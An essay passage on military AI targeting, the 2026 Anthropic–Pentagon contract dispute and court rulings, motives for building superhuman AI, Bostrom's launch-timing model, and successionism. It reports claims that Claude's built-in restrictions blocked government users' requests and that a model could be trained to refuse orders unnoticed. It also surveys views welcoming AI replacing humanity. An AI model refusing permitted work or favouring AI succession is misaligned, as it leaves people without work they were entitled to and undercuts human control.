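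The law of war is harder to change. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take feasible precautions, whatever software they use. But what an officer can feasibly check depends on how many targets arrive that day and how many colleagues can help. As Minab shows, a military can keep the duty to verify targets while removing most of the people who would help carry it out.

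The most important reply is that automation could save civilians. Software does not panic or seek revenge, and a machine can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some. Such a check might well have saved the school.

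Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but greater accuracy does not guarantee fewer deaths if it leads to more attacks. If the share of strikes on wrong targets fell from 2% to 1% while the number of strikes rose from 200 to 1,000 a day, wrong strikes would rise from four to ten a day.

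### From drones to superhuman AI

The pressure for autonomous drones is only weakly connected to the building of superhuman AI. A drone that follows a truck needs a small image-recognition program on a computer that uses tens of watts, while large AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts. Ukraine could automate every drone it owns without training a frontier model. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs would not restrict such drones, so an army could support it without giving up the weapons it most wants now.

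Private investors, rather than armed forces, seem to pay for most frontier AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together these are worth at most $800 million, less than half of one per cent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI, according to Hegseth's memorandum. If the Pentagon stopped buying models, the companies would very probably keep building them.

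The connection is stronger for systems that plan and advise. One of the seven projects in the memorandum, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Another project gives leading commercial models to the department's three million staff. These uses need general ability, so each improvement in frontier models has military value. They also put frontier models inside secret networks, where a misaligned system could do more harm and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

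Military use also makes restraint harder to negotiate. A government that depends on frontier models for its defence will be reluctant to slow their development or to let foreign inspectors into the data centres that run them. But the Pentagon depends on private companies for these models, and a company can refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms.

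## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use its AI. It kept the limits, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers and barred Anthropic from its supply chain.

### The contract and the two exclusions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. The fullest record of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It relies mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

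Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for many purposes, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the military used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user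 intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

By then Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might tamper with government systems. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

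Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped cloud companies with military contracts from renting computers to Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose this ban.

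On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

### The rivals that accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to "all lawful use" of its models in classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after criticism.

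OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons is weaker than Anthropic's, although OpenAI appeared to have won the same limits that Anthropic lost government business over. The wording that OpenAI published ruled out independent control of these weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control, and the Pentagon writes that policy and can change it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because the two companies are rivals.

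Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose on classified work. In May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with several companies, including Microsoft and Amazon.

### The government's case

Amodei, unlike the president who commands the armed forces, was not elected. If each supplier could forbid lawful operations, a commander would have to plan around several companies' policies, which might change. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

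Two incidents made this worry more concrete. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

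The government's claim that Anthropic might shut down a model remotely was weak, because Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the military has installed it. The government's lawyers later stopped relying on this claim. Their argument about new versions was stronger. The military will want each improved model, and Anthropic decides how to train it. A company with strong views about war could train a model to refuse certain orders, and the military might not notice until an operation was under way.

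Lin answered that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new model and choose when to install it. Testers could still miss a rare refusal, especially if they have only a month, but the same is true of models from OpenAI or Google. That risk is a stronger reason to test every supplier's models more carefully than to exclude one supplier.

The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the limits would have had little effect on the military, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

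### Anthropic's case

Amodei's argument from reliability requires only that the developer know more than generals do about how its model fails, not that it know more about war. An engine maker can likewise refuse to certify its engine above a certain temperature without claiming a veto over air strategy. The comparison fits autonomous weapons well but surveillance less well, because Anthropic also objected to what a working surveillance system would do.

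Anthropic also argued that punishing a refusal would frighten every other supplier. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual value. Another supplier that saw a 10% chance of the same loss would face an expected loss of $200 million, twice the most it could lose by going without such a contract for a year.

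There is some evidence that others were afraid. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Acting in a personal capacity, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers were signing or negotiating their own contracts.

### Two laws and two rulings

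Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It had to file separately because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review exclusions under the newer of the two laws.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, first enacted in the 2011 defence act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
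| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | A later chance to respond was enough |

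Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a saboteur. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He gave Congress no discussion of milder measures. The rules assigned the risk assessment to the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal strengthened her view that the security rationale was a pretext.

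She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had announced the punishment on social media before officials prepared the formal case for it, and had accused the company of "arrogance".

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law more broadly. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, so its conduct could fit both terms. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions",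 but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The majority responded to the lack of a kill switch by considering future versions, since the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority's opinion also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, health officials had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas and Rao concluded that the President and the Secretary, not judges, must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

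Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". The word ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it should be read in light of those terms. On her reading, the law covers deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

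Henderson's argument seems stronger. On the majority's reading, almost any software company that enforces a licence could qualify as a supply chain risk, because licences prohibit some uses. But Congress chose broader words in 2018 than it had used before, and the majority could reasonably give that change some effect.

The difference between the laws explains only part of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the free speech question was much the same in both cases, and the courts answered it differently. The government argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was not punished until it refused the contract term. Lin was also judging Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any business with Anthropic, which are harder to explain as purchasing decisions. Politics may have played a part,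 since Trump appointed Katsas and Rao and Joe Biden appointed Lin, though Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

### After the rulings

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

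For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### What the limits achieved

Anthropic never agreed to the two uses, but it could not prevent the Pentagon from buying similar models without those limits. Even a complete victory in court would not have changed this. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Anthropic never claimed otherwise. As in Gan's model, one company's restraint did less than a rule for all companies would have.

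Signing contracts with those rivals was much faster than replacing Claude. Among civilian agencies, the government's personnel agency blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude, and was still using it alongside the Maven targeting system when the war with Iran began the day after the break. Some contractors had built Claude into their own products and had to re-engineer them.

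Before the August ruling, the government's lawyers were still arguing that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts. Lin attributed this to a temporary order she had issued in March, so the lack of losses is imperfect evidence that Claude was hard to replace. But her order left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by ordinary means, and the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation.

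Officials also wanted Anthropic's newer technology. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model. A top Pentagon official still reaffirmed the blacklist in September (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

A supplier with an unusually good or deeply embedded product therefore has some bargaining power, but it loses that power as customers adapt to alternatives. Anthropic might have kept its limits if xAI, OpenAI and Google had all insisted on the same ones. But each stood to gain business by accepting the Pentagon's terms while another company refused.

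Congress could remove that temptation by writing the two limits into law. "Any lawful use" would then exclude the prohibited uses for every supplier, and elected representatives would have set the rule.

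## Why people set out to build superhuman AI

A law on AI is easier to pass and enforce if developers accept it, and whether they do depends partly on why they are building AI. Few of them say they want machines to replace humanity. They talk about curing disease, making money, discovering things, living longer, or keeping the technology from less responsible people, and many have several of these motives.

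### Cures, money and discovery

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives one of the fullest accounts of the benefits people hope for. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That might mean treating or preventing nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years.

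He is less confident about poverty, because intelligence alone cannot fix corruption or weak institutions. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poor countries. Ten years at that rate would raise income per head in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $12,400, close to China's level today.

Sam Altman has made similar promises. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year, which he thought could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that developers should solve alignment and then make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated", as quoted in Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*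 that Altman was offering reassurance when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

The hope of curing diseases is a strong reason to build AI that is good at biology, but a weaker reason to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Amodei thinks general ability is necessary, because most of the gain would come from a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments. But one of his main examples of AI solving a hard problem in biology is AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

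One motive is profit. When Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, launched in 2025, its founders noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. In private notes from 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The notes emerged in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another co-founder, and OpenAI says Musk quoted them out of context.

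According to Raffi Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* article *The Doomsday Invention*, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, said in 2015 that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had similarly said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about its use afterwards.

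Others want superhuman AI because they hope it will help them live longer. Ray Kurzweil, who joined Google in 2012 to work on machine intelligence, hopes to live indefinitely. In 2005 he predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He would be 97 then, so if AI development paused for ten years, he might die before that happened.

Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, had religious hopes for AI and founded a church called Way of the Future, whose stated purpose included the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He told *Wired* in 2017 that he wanted the machine to treat humans as its "beloved elders". He expected machines to take charge, which puts him close to successionism, the view that AI should take humanity's place, but he wanted people to survive and be looked after. The church closed within a few years, though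 Levandowski announced a revival in 2023. There is little sign that it influenced any frontier developer, but Amodei's essay warns against a milder version of this attitude, in which company leaders talk about AI like prophets leading their people to salvation.

### "Better us than them"

Several founders of AI companies have argued that somebody will build superhuman AI anyway, so somebody careful should do it. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. Because the email was private, it is fairly good evidence that Altman believed what he wrote, although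 he was also trying to win Musk's support.

Anthropic gives much the same reason for existing. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it calls its strategy "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless.

This reasoning works only if the newcomer is more careful than the companies it might beat and its arrival does not make those companies much less careful. Suppose an existing developer has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if nobody challenges it. A newcomer would have a 25% chance, but the race would raise the existing developer's risk to 40%. If each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system is dangerous, the overall risk is 32.5%, so the newcomer has increased the risk despite being the safer developer. It would need more than a two-in-three chance of winning to reduce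 the overall risk. If the race raised the existing developer's risk only to 32%, the overall risk would fall to 28.5% with equal chances of winning.

History shows how this reasoning can create more competitors. OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google. People who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, incorporated xAI, then signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said in July that he would pause AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence.

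There is also some evidence that newcomers made Google hurry. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made [Google] dance". Two months later, Google merged its two main AI laboratories. It already had strong researchers and its own chatbots, so it might have sped up anyway.

OpenAI recognized this danger in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is the rival project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has kept competing with Anthropic and Google.

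Founders also have to judge how careful they themselves would be, and their colleagues may disagree with that judgment. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, creating an "AGI dictatorship". They said it would therefore be a bad idea to set up OpenAI so that Musk could become a dictator himself.

The founders reply that staying out has drawbacks too. OpenAI's charter argues that a group has to be at the cutting edge to influence what AI does to society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". If he is right, a careful newcomer speeds up development only a little and gains influence over standards. Safety frameworks did spread from Anthropic to its rivals,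 which is some evidence for this. Anthropic was also able to refuse the Pentagon's terms only because it had a model the Pentagon wanted, though the Pentagon then turned to companies that accepted them.

The argument for starting one more careful AI company seems stronger now than it was in 2015. In Gan's model of racing companies, a third competitor adds far more danger than a fifth, so another careful company does less harm when the field is already crowded. But the field is crowded partly because earlier founders accepted the same argument.

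The claim that nobody can stop AI also deserves some doubt. In the January essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. He allowed for a slight slowdown, in which chip controls would give democracies a lead of a few years and they could use that time to develop AI more carefully under common rules. By the autumn he was calling for a law with speed limits. The political options seem to depend partly on what people in his position are willing to ask for.

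### Bostrom's argument about people alive today

Critics often compare building superhuman AI to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers the comparison with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and successful superhuman AI might save many of them. His basic model makes five main assumptions:

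- Only people alive today count.
- Without superhuman AI, they have 40 years left on average.
- If it succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years.
- If it fails, everyone dies immediately.
- Each year of waiting reduces the risk of failure by a fixed percentage of what remains.

If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with risk x increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any risk below 97.1%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33.3%.

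The answer changes a great deal if the launch can be delayed. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, so two more people in every 100 would survive the launch. But about 2.5 in every 100 die during that year, and two of those would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and the best wait in the model is only 8.1 months.

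More generally, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superhuman AI (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times, with this threshold in the last column.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch once risk falls to |
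|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |

Slow safety progress strengthens the model's case for launching despite the risk, because waiting reduces the risk so little. But changing how people value the future can reverse this result. With no safety progress and a 50% risk, launching at once is the best choice in the model, but never launching is best if people value each future year 3% less than the one before.

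The length of the extra life matters as much. The best delay in the 20% example is eight months with Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan, but more than four years with Amodei's forecast of 150 years. It would be almost 11 years if success added only 20 years of life.

Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once developers can study the finished system. This version usually favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

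### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most obvious objection is that the model leaves out everyone not yet born. A delay of a few years would do future generations very little harm, while extinction would mean they never exist, so counting them favours more patience. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Counting future people does not rule out all risk, though. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more.

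A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that people alive today care about humanity's future. The critic suggested that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out happy lives. Bostrom replied that governments in practice spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, and that working out what one moral view implies is useful even if that view isn't the whole truth. Both points seem right, but a government can put present citizens first and still care deeply about extinction.

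The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superhuman AI, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. People's interests also differ, as Bostrom acknowledges. In the 20% example, his formula implies that an immediate launch is best for somebody with 10 years left to live, while a delay of about four years is best for somebody with 60 years left. An early launch would therefore expose many young people to a risk they had good reason to refuse.

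Besides allowing more safety research, a delay could give ordinary medicine or specialised AI time to slow ageing, so that people could wait longer for AGI without dying. In one version of the model, where AGI is ready now and starts with a 50% risk, the best delay rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if slower ageing lowers death rates before launch. Bostrom agrees, but warns that a badly designed pause could drive work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He considers it less risky for a leading developer to use up its own lead on precautions, though current leads last only months.

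### The call for a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement.

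Hinton was one of them, ten years after his remark about discovery. Hardin's announcement for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and five Nobel laureates. Prince Harry, Meghan and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it.

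In a poll the institute commissioned, 64% of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable. But developers don't have to follow petitions or polls, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley ignored the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

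Some of the builders' motives are compatible with such a ban, at least in principle.

| Motive | Restraint it could accept | Likely objection to the 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Curing disease and ending poverty | Proof of safety first, if specialised AI for medicine can continue | Patients die while scientists look for consensus |
| Profit | A limit that binds rivals too, or compensation | Investors have already paid for the data centres |
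| Curiosity | Proof of safety before building, if other research stays open | The ban might cover the most interesting experiments |
| Longer life | A delay short enough to survive, or faster medical research as compensation | The ban has no end date |
| Religious hope | Probably nothing | It forbids what the believer hopes for |
| "Better us than them" | A limit that binds every rival, with verification | Less careful developers might cheat |

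In theory, founders whose only motive is "better us than them" have no reason to keep building once everyone else has stopped. Altman told Musk in 2015 that their project would "aggressively support all regulation". But OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which suggests either that it thought the bill was badly designed or that other motives had become stronger.

How many people alive today would die during the ban depends on how quickly safety improves. Suppose scientists would agree that superhuman AI was safe once the risk fell from 20% to 1%. If research cut the risk by a tenth each year, this would take about 28 years, and about half of them would have died by then at the death rate Bostrom uses. If research halved the risk each year, it would take a little over four years, and about a tenth would have died.

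## People who want machines to succeed humanity

A small number of researchers, engineers and investors hold some form of successionism, the view that it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. A ban that lasts until superhuman AI is safe for people will appeal only to those who want humanity to remain, and successionists do not insist on that. The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the word "successionism", but the idea is decades older.

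### Versions of successionism

Successionists disagree about whether replacement is something to aim for, to allow under conditions, or simply to accept.

| Version | What its holders believe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement as a goal | Humanity should build better beings and then make way for them | The philosopher Derek Shiller |
| Conditional replacement | AI may take over if it proves worthy, for instance by being conscious | The astronomer Martin Rees |
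| Inevitable succession | AI will take over eventually, and people should welcome it | The computer scientist Richard Sutton |
| Merging by choice | People should be free to turn themselves partly or wholly into machines | The inventor Ray Kurzweil |

Successionists also disagree about what humans would lose. In some versions people go on living while AI makes all the important decisions, and in others no people are left, so any value in the world lies in the experiences of machines. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but feared it less than everyone dying. He barely counts as a successionist, since he sounds resigned to the outcome.

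The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term leaves out people who want to become machines themselves. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that hopes to digitise brains. Torres thinks ordinary humans would be useless to such "posthumans" and would use up resources, so it is implausible that the two would live alongside each other, though they could in principle.

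That may be a fair forecast of what posthumans would do, but Altman could want to merge without wanting anyone else to disappear. The resources at stake might also be small. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could use all the Sun's light would give up very little by leaving the Earth to humans. Torres's broader category makes the wish for human extinction look much more common than the evidence supports.

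Peter Thiel, the technology investor, is a borderline case. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, then explained that he wanted technology to transform human bodies and minds. That goal seems closer to people choosing to merge with technology than to machines replacing them.

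Other people would welcome human extinction with no successor. The critic Adam Kirsch calls them anti-humanists in *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*. They see extinction as a just punishment for the damage people have done to nature, and generally distrust the technology that successionists admire. Neither group has much in common with murderous cults such as Aum Shinrikyo.

### From Moravec to effective accelerationism

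The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its most influential early form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He predicted a "postbiological" world in which humans' machine descendants had displaced them. In a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he wrote that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves". He was not alarmed, because children inherit knowledge and culture as well as genes, and he thought machines could inherit the knowledge and culture. He later called such machines "ourselves in more potent form".

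*Mind Children* also described how a person's mind might be moved into a computer. A robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of the patient's brain, lets the patient check that nothing feels different, removes the layer, and moves on to the next until the simulation has replaced the whole brain. In a passage that Bill Joy quoted in 2000, Moravec argued that competition with machines in a completely free market would squeeze people who stayed biological out of existence, although taxes on robot labour might support them in comfort for a long time.

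Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, thought the idea of machines succeeding humanity would cause a war. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he divided people into Cosmists, who would build godlike machines called artilects, and Terrans, who would try to stop them. He argued that the Terrans would have to attack before the machines became too powerful to defeat, and that the Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. He expected a war fought with late 21st-century weapons to kill billions of people.

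De Garis got that number mainly by extrapolating from the rising death tolls of past wars, which is weak evidence about a war over AI. Nothing like two armed camps exists so far. But he is a clear example of someone who believed the danger was enormous and kept working anyway, because the prospect of building such machines inspired him so much.

A private argument between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page did more to make the idea known. At Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes this account from *Business Insider*. Most versions of the story come from Musk, but the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, wrote that Page considered digital life the natural and desirable next step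 in cosmic evolution. Page has said very little about it in public.

Musk's position has since become less clear. In August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in April 2025 he wrote that this increasingly appeared to be the case, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and is then no longer needed. On October 5, 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this to mean machines should replace humans.

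The post does not quite say that, since a species could send machines to the stars and survive at home. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) notes that Musk was still warning about AI's risks. Two weeks later he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not realistically keep control of machines vastly smarter than themselves. In an edited Chinese translation by the WeChat account AGI 2050, republished by the website Huxiu, he expects such machines to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. He hopes an AI built to be curious and truthful would find humanity worth keeping. He therefore seems to accept losing control but not extinction.

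Richard Sutton has the strongest scientific reputation of the current successionists. He helped found reinforcement learning and shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for that work. In a 2023 talk he said that machines might "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. In a February 2026 lecture he described AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and urged his audience to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*).

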